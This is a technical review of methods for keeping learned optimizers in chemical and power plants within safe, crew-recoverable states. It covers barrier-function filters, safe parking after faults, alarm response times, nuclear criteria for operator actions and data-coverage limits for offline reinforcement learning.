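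Their first test used a unicycle model, which describes a vehicle by its sideways position, speed and heading. The trained backup made the safe set about 40 percent larger than a conventional backup did, and the typical sideways tracking error of the filtered controller fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. In a separate study with a longer backup period, the safe set covered 98.18 percent of a reference set computed on a grid with Hamilton-Jacobi methods. This figure is for one cross-section of a three-variable model, so it is not evidence of similar coverage for a plant with dozens of variables.

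The second vehicle was a quadrotor, described by ten variables. It had to stay below a ceiling while attempting a loop, and it did so in all 10,000 test flights. The trained backup could recover the quadrotor from 84 percent of the relevant states, compared with 60 percent for the conventional backup. Close to the ceiling, the figures were 69.3 percent for the trained backup and 35.5 percent for the conventional one.

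When the researchers removed the filter after training, no flights were safe. The test was severe because the quadrotor's assigned path deliberately crossed the ceiling, but an optimizer trained with a filter can evidently come to depend on it completely. In a plant, a fault in the filter should therefore also stop the optimizer. Training without the filter and adding it afterwards also kept every flight safe, but tracking was 41 to 45 percent worse.

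### When the model is wrong or unknown

The quadrotor filter used an exact model, which no plant has. If fouling halved the reactor's cooling, its kernel would shrink to 5 K, but a filter using the old model would still accept 7 K.

One remedy is to estimate the model's error while the plant runs. In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025), the filter compares the plant's measured behaviour with the model's prediction and treats the difference as a disturbance. It includes the estimated disturbance in the predicted path and demands an extra margin for the error that remains. If the disturbance never exceeds δ and never changes faster than v, the error after t minutes is at most

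δe^(−λt) + (v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

where λ sets how fast the estimator reacts. Suppose an unmodelled disturbance could heat the reactor by up to 0.3 K per minute and could change by at most 0.01 K per minute each minute. With λ = 0.5 per minute, the possible error falls from 0.3 to about 0.02 K per minute within ten minutes, so the filter can safely relax much of its margin. The estimator suits slow changes such as fouling. A pump that trips changes the disturbance almost instantly, which breaks the assumption about v just when the crew most needs the guarantee.

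In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) assumed no known model, only a backup controller and a set of states within which it can keep the plant. The software learns the plant's dynamics from data as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction and is less certain where there is less data. The filter, often called a shield, predicts a series of ellipsoids instead of a single path. Each ellipsoid is meant to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The optimizer keeps control only if every ellipsoid lies within the limits and the last lies inside the backup controller's set. The ellipsoids are larger where there is less data, so the shield is stricter there.

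Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley and steering around obstacles. The shielded controller broke some limits early in training, while the learned model was still poor, but by the end it broke none in any task. Those early violations would be unacceptable in a plant, so engineers would have to fit the model to historical data before letting the optimizer act.

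The last task was a hopping robot with eleven observed variables. The shield intervened at every step, so the backup controller ran the robot throughout. The robot never fell and earned the full reward for staying upright. A plant filter with too small a backup set would fail in the same way, keeping the plant safe but overriding the optimizer so often that it saved nothing.

The guarantee also weakens with time. Most of the tests allowed a failure probability of one in 100,000 at each step, and these probabilities add up. If a plant filter checked one action a minute, the total allowed probability would reach 100% after 69 days, and the guarantee would no longer limit the risk. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that a tolerance that shrinks over time keeps the total small forever, but the test then becomes gradually stricter as the plant runs.

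The aircraft filter, the sum-of-squares method, the trained backup and the Gaussian-process shield were all tested on vehicles, robots or simple moving objects. None was tested on a process plant, where delays are longer, many quantities go unmeasured and the crew can change the equipment by hand. The closest work on process equipment is older and deals with what to do after a failure.

### Safe parking

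Suppose a failed valve prevents a plant from staying at its normal operating point until technicians repair the valve. Shutting down is expensive, and leaving the other controls unchanged may let the plant drift to a state from which it cannot return. In *Safe-Parking of Nonlinear Process Systems*, Gandhi and Mhaskar (2008) proposed running the plant at a temporary steady state, called a safe-park point, during the repair.

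They assumed that a failed valve moves to a known position, such as fully closed, as many valves do by design. For each such failure, an engineer can list in advance the steady states that the remaining controls could hold. Each has a stability region, the set of states from which a given controller can bring the plant to that point. A steady state qualifies as a safe-park point if it meets two conditions:

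1. The plant's state at the moment of the fault lies in the stability region of the parking point, using only the controls that still work.
2. The parking point lies in the stability region of the normal operating point, using all the controls.

The first condition ensures that the plant can reach the parking point, and the second ensures that it can return. An engineer can check the second condition in advance, but the first depends on where the plant is when the fault occurs.

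Their example was a simulated stirred-tank reactor with two variables, concentration and temperature. It normally ran at 0.447 kmol per cubic metre and 393 K, with 10 kJ of heat added per second. After 0.16 minutes, while the reactor was still approaching this point, the heating valve failed shut. After that, the controller could only cool the reactor or change the concentration of the feed, and no combination of these could hold the reactor at its normal operating point.

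Gandhi and Mhaskar compared two points at which to park the reactor. At S1 the reactor held 1.05 kmol per cubic metre at 396 K, and at S2 it held 0.93 kmol per cubic metre at 393 K. The controller could bring the reactor to either point and keep it there. After the heating valve was repaired at 8 minutes, the reactor returned to normal operation from S2 but could not do so from S1, which lay outside the stability region of the normal operating point. The two points differ by only 3 K and 0.12 kmol per cubic metre, and both would look steady on a control-room display. Unless someone had calculated the stability region, operators who parked at S1 would learn that they could not return to normal operation only when they tried.

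When several points qualify, the method compares the weighted penalties for deviations in the reactor's state and controls. A third point, S3, also allowed a return. In simulation, the penalty for parking was 4072 at S2 and 1105 at S3. A quick estimate made when the fault occurred had given 2406 for S2 and 1209 for S3. It ranked the points correctly but put the penalty for S2 about 40 percent too low.

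*A safe-parking framework to handle faults in nonlinear process systems* (Gandhi, 2010) extended the method to inaccurate models, missing measurements and connected units, and applied it to a simulated styrene polymerization reactor. Model uncertainty shrinks the stability regions. When measurements are missing, the controller has to estimate part of the state. In one simulation, a controller that parked immediately, before its estimates had settled, never reached its chosen point. A controller that waited for the estimates to settle and then chose a different point was able to park and later return. A crew that has just taken over must also choose between acting early and first finding out what state the plant is in.

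For connected units, Gandhi looked for a parking point that would let the next unit keep running normally. In a simulation of two reactors in series, one point was acceptable for the first reactor alone but made normal operation of the second impossible. For another fault, no suitable point existed, so both reactors had to be parked together.

Safe parking could also confine an optimizer before anything fails. An engineer would list the failures to cover and allow the optimizer into a state only if, for each failure, that state lies in the stability region of a valid parking point. For a plant with 20 valves and motors, the engineer would have to calculate parking points and their stability regions for 20 single failures and another 190 pairs.

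### Regions that change while the plant runs

A fixed safe region has to suit the worst conditions the plant may meet, so it is needlessly small the rest of the time. In *Operational Safety of Chemical Processes via Safe Model Predictive Control*, Albalawi, Durand and Christofides let the region change during operation. Their method uses a Lyapunov function V(x), which is zero at the steady state and positive elsewhere. A known controller can always reduce V within the stability region. The states where V is below a value ρ_s form a region around the steady state. A separate safety logic unit sets ρ_s from information such as the likelihood of an equipment failure.

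If the plant is outside the new region, the predictive controller has to keep V(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ shrinks towards the new value:

dρ/dt = K(ρ_s − ρ)

The controller chooses K along with its ordinary actions and is penalized while ρ is above ρ_s, so it tends to shrink the region as fast as the equipment allows. In the one-variable reactor, let V = x². Suppose the reactor is 7 K above normal when the safety logic reduces the region to 3 K, so ρ has to fall from 49 to 9. At 7 K above normal, full cooling can support a K of about 0.1 per minute. If K stays at 0.1, the reactor has to be within 4.9 K of normal after ten minutes.

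In the economic version of the controller, the optimizer may move the plant freely inside the region as prices or conditions change, and has to reduce V only when the plant is outside. Christofides's group also developed a Safeness Index, which assigns each state a number, and a predictive controller that keeps this number below a threshold. Such an index can be high for a dangerous combination of values even if each value is acceptable on its own.

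Moving to a region around a different steady state is harder. The controller is certain to complete the move if the old safe region lies entirely within the new steady state's stability region, but Albalawi and colleagues could not guarantee this if part of it lies outside. Requiring the plant to reach the new region by a deadline may leave the controller with no solution, while only penalizing it for being outside that region may mean that it never arrives.

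The safety logic could also shrink the region to suit the crew, although the researchers did not propose this. It might do so at night, when a single operator is on duty, or on a shift where nobody has practised a manual takeover. Someone would first have to work out how large a region each crew could manage.

### Whether the guarantee extends to people

All of these guarantees assume an automatic controller that reacts almost at once and has good information about the plant. The quadrotor filter of Yun and colleagues took less than a millisecond per decision. Gandhi and Mhaskar gave their controller the exact concentration in the reactor at every moment and let it plan its moves over 1.2 seconds. None of the studies included an operator, so a filter can allow a state from which no crew could recover the plant.

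In the one-variable reactor, the filter accepts a temperature 7 K above normal. If a single failure stopped both the optimizer and the backup controller at that temperature, and heating or cooling dropped to zero, the reactor would pass the edge of its viability kernel, 10 K above normal, in just over three and a half minutes. The crew would have to notice the failure, decide on full cooling and start it within that time.

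If the backup controller works, the crew never has to recover the plant from 7 K, because the controller first returns it to the backup set, where the crew takes over. This protection fails if a single fault can disable both the optimizer and the backup controller, for example because they share a server, temperature sensor or valve. It also fails for any fault that the backup's designers left out. The backup controller should therefore be as independent of the optimizer as a shutdown system is of ordinary control.

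The reply also makes the choice of backup set more important, since the crew would take over there. A set that is convenient for a proof can still be unsuitable for operators. The normal operating point of Gandhi and Mhaskar's reactor is unstable, so the reactor would drift away from it if an operator left the controls alone. In a better backup set for a crew, the plant would change slowly, the operators would have run it there before, and their instruments could confirm that it had arrived.

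A better backup controller probably leads the filter to allow more states from which a crew could not recover the plant. The quadrotor's trained backup outperformed the conventional one mostly near the ceiling, in states from which the conventional one failed. In a plant, the added states would be those that need faster or more skilful control, where an operator with a few valves and a delay is likely to do even worse than a simple controller. An engineer who wants operators to be able to recover the plant might therefore choose a less capable backup.

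The filter's simulation could, for instance, leave the reactor without heating or cooling for five minutes, to represent a crew working out what has happened, before applying full cooling for ten minutes. The largest temperature difference that the filter allows then falls from 7.1 to 4.3 K. The mathematics still works if the filter counts the delay as part of the backup path. The simulation could include other human limits in the same way, such as moving one valve at a time or using only the steps in a written procedure.

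With a slower backup, the filter rejects states that leave too little time, but the simulated crew still always makes the right decision after exactly five minutes. A real crew might need three minutes or twelve, or might misread the alarm and cut the wrong flow. The engineer has to estimate the delay and the chance of error by observing people. If the true delay is ten minutes, the reactor that the filter accepted at 4.3 K will be beyond recovery before anyone starts the cooling.

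## Timing and task analysis: what changes when people must do the recovering

An automatic controller that acts immediately can hold the one-variable reactor anywhere within 10 K of its normal temperature. An operator first has to notice that something is wrong, work out which of several faults caused it, and perhaps send someone into the field to open a valve. The part of that range from which a crew could recover the reactor depends mostly on how quickly the crew acts.

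### A definition that someone could test

Whether a state is recoverable depends on the crew, its displays and the required probability of success. To test recoverability, an engineer must also specify the safe state, the starting fault and the time allowed. For the reactor, suppose the temperature controller fails and heating and cooling drop to zero. A testable claim might be that a two-person night shift, using the normal control-room displays, will bring the reactor within 2 K of its normal temperature in 30 minutes, without passing the 15 K limit, at least nine times out of ten.

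The crew-recoverable region is the set of starting states for which the claim is true:

R = {x₀ : Pr(the plant reaches S within time τ without leaving L) ≥ p}

As before, S is the set of safe states and L is the set of states within limits; τ is the time allowed and p is the required probability. The probability applies to one stated fault, crew and set of displays, and changing any of these changes the region. An optimizer should stay in the overlap of the regions for all the faults on the engineers' list, because nobody knows which fault will come next.

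To calculate R, an engineer can model the crew as a controller that starts late, makes few moves per minute, adjusts valves in coarse steps, sees only part of the plant's state and chooses from a finite list of procedures.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the fault stops all heating and cooling, so that u = 0, and the crew starts full cooling T minutes later. By then the temperature difference has grown from x₀ to x₀e^(aT). Full cooling can hold the reactor only if this is no more than U/a, so the largest deviation from which the crew can recover is

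x₀ = (U/a)e^(−aT)

With a = 0.1 per minute and U = 1 K per minute, the results are as follows.

| Delay before cooling starts | Crew uses full cooling | Crew uses half the cooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 K | 5 K |
| 5 minutes | 6.1 K | 3.0 K |
| 10 minutes | 3.7 K | 1.8 K |
| 20 minutes | 1.4 K | 0.7 K |

The last column is for a crew that is willing to use only half the available cooling, perhaps because it fears that chilling the vessel too fast would damage it. Each extra minute of delay removes about a tenth of the remaining range.

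The delay removes so much of the range because a deviation in this reactor doubles every seven minutes. If the growth rate a were 0.01 per minute, doubling would take over an hour, and a ten-minute delay would remove only 10 percent of the range. An engineer with limited time should therefore start with the units where deviations grow fastest.

The formula assumes that the model is exact, that nothing else disturbs the reactor and that the crew takes the right action at full strength. It also counts a reactor as recovered if the crew can merely hold it steady. Requiring the crew to bring it to within 2 K of normal in 30 minutes lowers the ten-minute figure from 3.7 to 3.3 K.

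The assumption that u drops to zero matters more. Many controllers instead freeze at their last output, which holds the reactor where it is until something disturbs it. If a steady disturbance heats the reactor by 0.3 K per minute from the moment of the failure, a crew that waits ten minutes can recover it only if it was at most 1.8 K above normal when the controller failed. If the crew waits just over 12 minutes, it cannot recover the reactor even from its normal temperature. If the output sticks at full heating, the reactor goes from normal to beyond recovery in seven minutes. The table therefore applies only to failures in which u drops to zero, and the engineer has to repeat the calculation for other kinds.

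Coarse and infrequent moves mainly restrict where the crew can hold the reactor afterwards. Suppose the crew adjusts the temperature once every five minutes and can choose only full heating, full cooling or neither. The reactor drifts between moves, so the crew can keep it at best within 3.2 K of normal, which misses a target of 2 K. If the crew can also choose half heating and half cooling, it can keep the reactor within 1.6 K and meet the target.

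### Process safety time and alarms

Process engineers call the time available the process safety time. In *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, Akintoye and Harrow (2016) cite the definition in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. It is the time between a failure that could cause a hazardous event and the event itself, assuming that the safety function does not act. For an alarm, they measure from the moment the process variable reaches the alarm setpoint. They first estimate the time by dividing the distance between the setpoint and the hazardous value by the variable's rate of change.

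Suppose the reactor has an alarm at 5 K above normal, and a failure has stopped both heating and cooling. When the alarm sounds, the temperature is 10 K below the limit and rising at 0.5 K per minute. It reaches the limit in 11 minutes, rather than the 20 it would take at a constant rate, because the rise speeds up. Operators have even less time to act, because full cooling stops being enough at 10 K above normal, which the reactor reaches 6.9 minutes after the alarm. Akintoye and Harrow guard against overestimating the time in either way. They check the first estimate with a dynamic simulation, and they allow the available time to end at the point where nobody can reliably prevent the event.

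Within this time, the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the plant has to respond. Suppose a crew takes two minutes to notice the alarm, four to diagnose the fault, one to decide and two to open a valve, and the cooling takes one more minute to reach the reactor. The total is ten minutes, so the crew can recover the reactor from 3.7 K. A better display that cut the diagnosis to one minute would raise this to 5.0 K.

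The same formula gives the highest workable alarm setting. For a crew that needs ten minutes after the alarm, that setting is 3.7 K. If the alarm is at 5 K and this crew waits for it, they will be too late, even if the reactor was only 1 K above normal when the controller failed. Akintoye and Harrow cite the EEMUA 191 alarm guide as recommending a minimum of 20 to 30 minutes for safety alarms. To give 20 minutes, the reactor's alarm would have to be at 1.4 K, where ordinary fluctuations might set it off so often that operators stopped taking it seriously.

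Real equipment can leave less time than the guide recommends. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three upsets in a column that recovers xylene. In the first, they closed a refrigerant valve, and the gas leaving a compressor warmed from 62 °C past its 80 °C setpoint towards a limit of 120 °C. In the second, a closed overhead valve raised the column's pressure. In the third, the feed stopped and a level transmitter failed, and the liquid at the bottom of the column drained away. All three upsets left much less time than the recommended minimum, so Akintoye and Harrow concluded that an alarm could not count as an effective layer of protection against any of them.

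The International Society of Automation's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually known as ISA-18.2, covers all alarms that reach the operator through the control system. Under this standard and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, an alarm must indicate a problem that requires a timely response, as exida's *Alarm Management* explains. A signal that only reports a normal condition, such as a stopped pump, is not an alarm. The 2022 edition of IEC 62682 treats the allowable response time and the consequence threshold as separate from the alarm setpoint. Plants work out each alarm's response time in a review called rationalization, which also records the alarm's cause, its consequence and what the operator should do.

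A learned optimizer can make these recorded times wrong without changing any alarm. Suppose it moves the reactor to a more productive but less stable operating point, with a = 0.15 instead of 0.1 per minute. Full cooling now works only up to 6.7 K. The time between the 5 K alarm and the point where full cooling stops working falls from 6.9 minutes to 1.9, but the alarm database still has the old figure. Engineers would have to recalculate the times across the optimizer's whole permitted range, or restrict it to operating points where the recorded times are still valid.

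exida's *Saved by the Bell* (2009) uses the same planning figure as HSE, one failure in ten demands, but only for operators with clear indications, suitable training, constant watch over the process and more than 20 minutes. Human performance can only be estimated, as a magazine article from ISA (2016) points out, and its author doubts that a designer could confidently assume one failure in a hundred.

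### How nuclear practice credits operators

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has worked since the 1970s on the question of when a plant's safety case may rely on a person. In 1978 it identified the need for criteria to decide which operator actions plants should automate. For a rough cost-benefit estimate, NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 demands early in an emergency and once in 1,000 later, when stress is lower. It assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands. The staff estimated that automation would cost $72 million and acknowledged that a more detailed analysis could change the benefit-to-cost ratio by a factor of ten to a hundred.

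The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, citing better training, plant-specific simulators, safety examinations of all plants and emergency procedures based on symptoms. Symptom-based procedures also help after an optimizer fails in an unfamiliar state, because an operator can start to restore a falling water level before knowing why it is falling.

An earlier proposal was to settle the question with standard time intervals from the American Nuclear Society's standard ANS-58.8. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 edition as giving designers simple timing rules for choosing between operator action and automatic protection. The society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) calculated separate intervals for diagnosis and for the operator's action. These were the minimum times a design had to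 provide before its safety analysis could count on the action. According to the summary from GlobalSpec, a standards catalogue, they were not meant to show how long operators actually take.

There was little evidence for the intervals. According to an early NRC report, the standard's own criteria acknowledged the lack of an adequate database. Oak Ridge National Laboratory began collecting data by recording 24 groups of operators on a reactor simulator. NRC correspondence shows that in 1995 an advisory committee still opposed using the standard to close the question because its technical basis was not available for review. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets criteria for identifying time-limited actions and for calculating, validating and tracking the time they need.

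The most useful guidance for process plants may be NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007). It covers actions that operators take outside the control room after a fire. An action is feasible if operators can complete it in the time available, and one success in three attempts is enough to show this. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it dependably under somewhat varying conditions. The time available must therefore cover diagnosis, implementation and a margin:

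time available ≥ diagnosis time + implementation time + margin

Implementation includes collecting tools and procedures, going to the equipment, operating it and checking that the action worked. The margin covers what a demonstration leaves out, such as a stiff valve, a locked door, water on the floor, or a crew slower than the one in the demonstration.

To find a suitable margin, NRC asked six specialists to estimate how long real crews would take. They aimed for about 95 percent confidence that an action would fail no more than once in a hundred times. In one scenario, a fire threatened a cooling-water system, and two operators had to go to different rooms, open electrical breakers and close a valve. The assumed demonstration took 24 minutes, and the specialists' estimates for a real fire ranged from 28 to 46 minutes. They disagreed most about closing a valve by hand, which took 4 minutes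 in the demonstration. Their estimates for that step ranged from 5 to 14 minutes. In a harder version, the fire had already closed three valves, and the estimated time rose from 32 minutes to between 43 and 60.

The specialists agreed that the time available should be at least twice the demonstrated time. NRC published this as an example of how to reason about margins and said it was not a rule. With the same margin, a demonstrated time of ten minutes in the reactor example would require 20 minutes to be available, which reduces the permitted deviation from 3.7 to 1.4 K.

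Doubling may not be enough for a crew that takes over from an optimizer in an unfamiliar state. The nuclear operators had trained on a procedure for each action, but much of this crew's work would be diagnosis, which is harder to demonstrate in advance. The specialists' warning also applies here, so a plant should not pick its most recently trained crew for the demonstration and let it prepare.

### Whether the display shows enough

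The delay formula assumes that the crew knows the reactor's condition. But suppose the temperature is 6 K above normal and the display shows only temperature. If the cooling equipment is clean, full cooling can recover the reactor. If fouling has halved the cooling, the reactor is already past the 5 K edge and the crew must do something else, such as stop the feed. These states look the same to the crew, so no rule based on the displayed temperature alone can choose the right action in both.

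Oishi, Mitchell and colleagues (2008), in *Invariance-Preserving Abstractions of Hybrid Systems*, developed a way to find such gaps. They use Hamilton-Jacobi methods to calculate, for each operating mode, the states from which the automation can stay within limits. Overlapping these sets divides the operating space into regions according to which user actions are still safe. Each region becomes one state in a simplified model, and standard software then merges the states that the user does not need to tell apart. The resulting model shows the minimum information a display must convey. An engineer can also compare an existing display with the model to see whether it hides a distinction the user needs.

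Their simpler example is a driver approaching a traffic light as it turns yellow. The intersection is 10 metres long and the light stays yellow for four seconds. The car can brake at 4 metres per second squared and may not exceed 24 metres per second. At that speed, it needs 72 metres to stop and can clear the intersection from up to 86 metres away. A driver who reacted instantly would always have at least one safe choice. With the model's reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the car needs 108 metres to stop, so a driver between 86 and 108 metres away can neither stop in time nor get across before the light turns red. Oishi and colleagues reduced their model to five dashboard messages, including "Unsafe".

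The larger example is the automatic landing of a large passenger jet, during which the pilot may have to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). According to the calculation, there are states from which the aircraft could land safely but could not safely go around. A pilot operating normally in one of these states would see no sign of trouble until the go-around began. A process plant could have the same problem if it ran steadily at a point where the crew's standard response, such as a rapid cut in feed, would break a limit.

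The order of steps in the procedure also changed the result. An earlier version of the model assumed that the pilot changed the wing flaps just as the go-around began. When the new version let the aircraft gain speed before the flap change, the region from which a go-around was safe grew considerably. Rewriting a recovery procedure might likewise enlarge a plant's crew-recoverable region without new equipment.

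The full landing model had 111 states before the researchers reduced it to a proposed display. They reported that tests in a commercial flight simulator confirmed problems the method had predicted. But the aircraft's motion had only three variables, and a finely detailed calculation took up to a day, so this method is as hard to apply to large plants as other Hamilton-Jacobi calculations.

Oishi and colleagues also assumed that the user takes in everything on the display. *Trust-based user-interface design for human-automation systems* (2020) makes a similar assumption about users with good situation awareness. It treats display design as a choice of which sensors to show, and measures how much of the system's state a user could work out and predict from them. For example, someone who sees a car's position change can work out its speed. In a control room with dozens of trends on several screens,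 an operator may have all the necessary information but not combine it in time. These methods are therefore better at showing that a display is inadequate than at showing that it is good enough.

The automation may also still be running while the crew acts. Matni and Oishi's *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control* divides human actions into those that assist the automation, those that are neutral and those that oppose it. In the one-variable reactor, suppose the operators can add up to 0.3 K per minute of heating or cooling by hand while the automatic controller uses its full range. The controller can then hold the reactor up to 13 K above normal if the operators assist it, 10 K if they do nothing and only 7 K if they oppose it by mistake. A display should therefore also show what the automation is doing.

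### Crews differ

One crew might start cooling after three minutes and another after twelve, which would put the edge of the reactor's crew-recoverable region at 7.4 K for the first and 3.0 K for the second. The people on a shift also change, and they are slower when tired. A single boundary for all crews could therefore be too loose for some shifts and needlessly strict for others.

The usual reply is to choose a percentile of response times, whose spread human reliability methods already estimate. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes a method that uses the median response time, the delay before the first cue and the time needed to act. Suppose crews take a median of six minutes to start cooling, and the logarithms of their times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5.

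| Share of crews that start in time | Delay to allow | Largest permitted deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 2.6 minutes | 7.7 K |
| 50 percent | 6.0 minutes | 5.5 K |
| 90 percent | 11.4 minutes | 3.2 K |
| 95 percent | 13.7 minutes | 2.6 K |
| 99 percent | 19.2 minutes | 1.5 K |

The percentile makes the choice of boundary explicit. Almost no crew could recover the reactor from above 7.7 K, so the optimizer should stay out of those states whoever is on duty. Between 2.6 and 7.7 K, recovery depends on the crew, so a plant could set different limits for different shifts.

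Measuring the higher percentiles is difficult. In a plant with five shift crews, there is only a 23 percent chance that at least one is slower than the 95th percentile of similar crews. It would take 59 crews to be 95 percent sure of including one that slow. NRC's specialists wanted 95 percent confidence of no more than one failure in a hundred, which would take 299 trials without a failure. In practice, the last rows of such a table depend largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

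A percentile of response times also leaves out crews that act quickly but do the wrong thing. If 8 percent of crews choose the wrong procedure and never correct it, only about 91 percent will succeed, even with a boundary that gives 99 percent of crews enough time. Keeping the reactor closer to normal would help those crews only if they used the extra time to discover their mistake.

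## Operating records: using the plant's history to limit the optimizer

Timing crews takes staff and simulator hours, whereas the historian already holds years of data on where the plant has run. Engineers can use these data to keep an optimizer within its data support, the part of the operating space with enough records to trust a model. However, plentiful records of a state are much weaker evidence that the crew can also handle it.

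### Measuring what the records cover

The simplest safeguard is to limit each variable to its own range. In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) found that the vast majority of earlier publications limited their models in this way. They warned that such ranges can exclude the best operating points and include states where the model is invalid.

Suppose a distillation column's feed averages 100 tonnes per hour with a standard deviation of 10, and its pressure averages 1.2 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1. The operators usually raise the two together, and the correlation between them is 0.95. If both variables are normally distributed, the column spends about 200 hours a year at 120 tonnes per hour or more, and about 200 hours at 1.0 bar or less. An optimizer limited only by each variable's historical range could therefore choose 120 tonnes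 per hour at 1.0 bar. The column would spend four or five hours a year with feed that high and pressure that low if the two varied independently, but with a correlation of 0.95 it spends practically none.

Measures that consider the variables together do detect the gap. The table uses a year of hourly records to compare the unseen combination with a familiar one. Distances are in standard deviations.

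| Measure | 120 t/h at 1.4 bar | 120 t/h at 1.0 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each variable | Inside both | Inside both |
| Joint density, as a share of its peak | 13 percent | Practically zero |
| Distance to the nearest record | About 0.02 | About 2 |
| Principal-component residual | 0 | 2.8 |

Joint density measures how closely the records are packed around a state. It is the most direct measure, but estimating it takes far more data as the number of variables grows. The distance to the nearest record is easier to calculate, although a single faulty reading can make an empty region look covered. Using the distance to the tenth-nearest record reduces this risk.

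Principal-component analysis finds the directions in which the records vary most. In this column, one direction (feed and pressure rising together) accounts for 97.5 percent of the variation. The residual is a state's distance from the line in that direction, typically 0.22 for the column's own records. The residual does not detect states too far along the line. A feed of 160 tonnes per hour at 1.8 bar has a residual of zero, though the column has never run near those conditions.

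Another approach is to train several models on the same records and compare their predictions, which usually agree where data is plentiful and diverge where it is sparse. But the predictions can also agree and all be wrong. If the column has never flooded, for example, none of the models was trained on data from flooding.

Separate ranges for each variable become much less useful as variables are added. If the records fill a ball that just touches both ends of every variable's range, the ball covers 79 percent of the box formed by those ranges when there are two variables and 0.25 percent when there are ten.

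A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains every record. It still includes any holes in the data. If operators run a compressor at 4,000 or 5,000 revolutions per minute but avoid 4,500 because it vibrates there, the hull includes 4,500. Schweidtmann and colleagues therefore look for holes and separate clusters first. Their program connects records that lie within a certain distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and checks which gaps persist. If any do, it trains a classifier to draw a curved boundary around the data. Otherwise it uses the hull. The optimizer then has to stay inside the boundary. A setting caps the share of records the classifier may leave out as outliers, which in a plant could include records of rare upsets that a crew has handled.

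The number of records can also exaggerate coverage. A column that holds steady for a day produces 1,440 one-minute records, but these contain hardly more information than a single record.

### Why offline learning needs a limit

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller on stored records, without experimenting on the plant. *HOFLON* (2025), which describes a method for start-ups and product changes, explains that the main difficulty is estimating the value of combinations of states and actions that the records do not contain. Optimization makes these errors worse because it favours the action with the highest estimate. Suppose 100 unrecorded actions are all worth zero, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5, so the optimizer will choose that action over a well-recorded one worth 1.

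*Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (Chan, Evripidou and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without a limit. The data came from 100 simulated start-ups of a polymerization reactor, run by ordinary controllers with different tunings. The coolant temperature could range from 280 to 400 K, but in all 100 start-ups it stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, less than 4 percent of the available range.

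The learned controller picks the action with the highest value of

μ − κσ

minus a small penalty for abrupt moves. Here μ is the predicted return (the total score for the rest of the run, with later rewards counting for less), σ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets how strongly uncertainty counts against an action. With κ = 0, 13 of 15 start-ups failed. With κ = 3, none did, and the median return was 13,464, compared with an average of 10,414 in the historical runs. The controller can outperform its own training data because it combines good actions from different runs.

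The original HOFLON method instead penalized combinations that a neural network could not reconstruct well. Without this penalty, 4 of 15 start-ups failed. In one typical state, the penalty varied by only 0.024 units while the predicted return varied by 247, but the penalty determined the choice between actions whose predicted returns were almost equal.

These tests strongly support some limit on offline learning, at least in this simulation, where only the measurement noise and the trained model changed between runs. Neither penalty is a hard boundary, because a large enough predicted return can outweigh it, and Chan and colleagues do not claim a guarantee for the whole run. Staying close to the data also worsened temperature control with one version of the model, which remained within the recorded region only when κ was at least 3 and then settled 2 K away from its target.

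### DeepThermal

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes an offline learning system installed at four coal-fired power plants in China. The system recommends settings for the coal mills, air valves and other equipment that affect combustion. It was trained on one to two years of records from more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables. Merging similar signals left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions, with typically one to two million records at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds. The researchers left out very old data because the equipment had since changed.

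They first trained a simulator on these records. It is a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Following the plant's structure, one block predicts how the mills grind the coal, the next uses that result to predict combustion, and the last predicts the steam conditions. The researchers added noise to the training data to make the simulator less sensitive to small errors. Its typical prediction error was less than half that of a standard recurrent network.

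The controller then learned from a mixture of real records and simulated steps. Its reward weighted combustion efficiency at 80 percent and lower nitrogen oxide emissions at 20 percent. A separate part of the program estimated the penalty for breaking limits on load, pressure and temperature, and training kept the expected total penalty below a threshold. Because this constraint applies to an average, it does not rule out a brief violation.

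A procedure called restrictive exploration determines which simulated steps the controller may learn from:

1. The program adds small random changes to the simulator's inputs and measures how much the predictions vary. If they vary too much, it discards the step.
2. For the remaining steps, a second neural network estimates how dense the real records are around that combination of state and action.
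3. Steps in dense regions keep their full reward. In sparse regions, the program divides the reward by 1 + κ(l − p), where p is the estimated density score, l is the threshold and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

With κ = 5, a step whose score is 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward. The controller can therefore still learn to enter sparsely recorded states if the reward there is high enough. Zhan and colleagues intended this because they wanted to go beyond the operators' habitual strategies. They set the density threshold at a percentile of the real data, and tested the 10th, 40th and 70th percentiles on simulated robots. At the 40th percentile, 40 percent of the real records would count as sparse. The best setting depended on the simulator's accuracy, so choosing the threshold means deciding how far to trust the simulator.

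The filters operate during training. When the plant is running, the system shows its recommendations beside the current settings, with colours marking the largest differences. The operators make the changes themselves.

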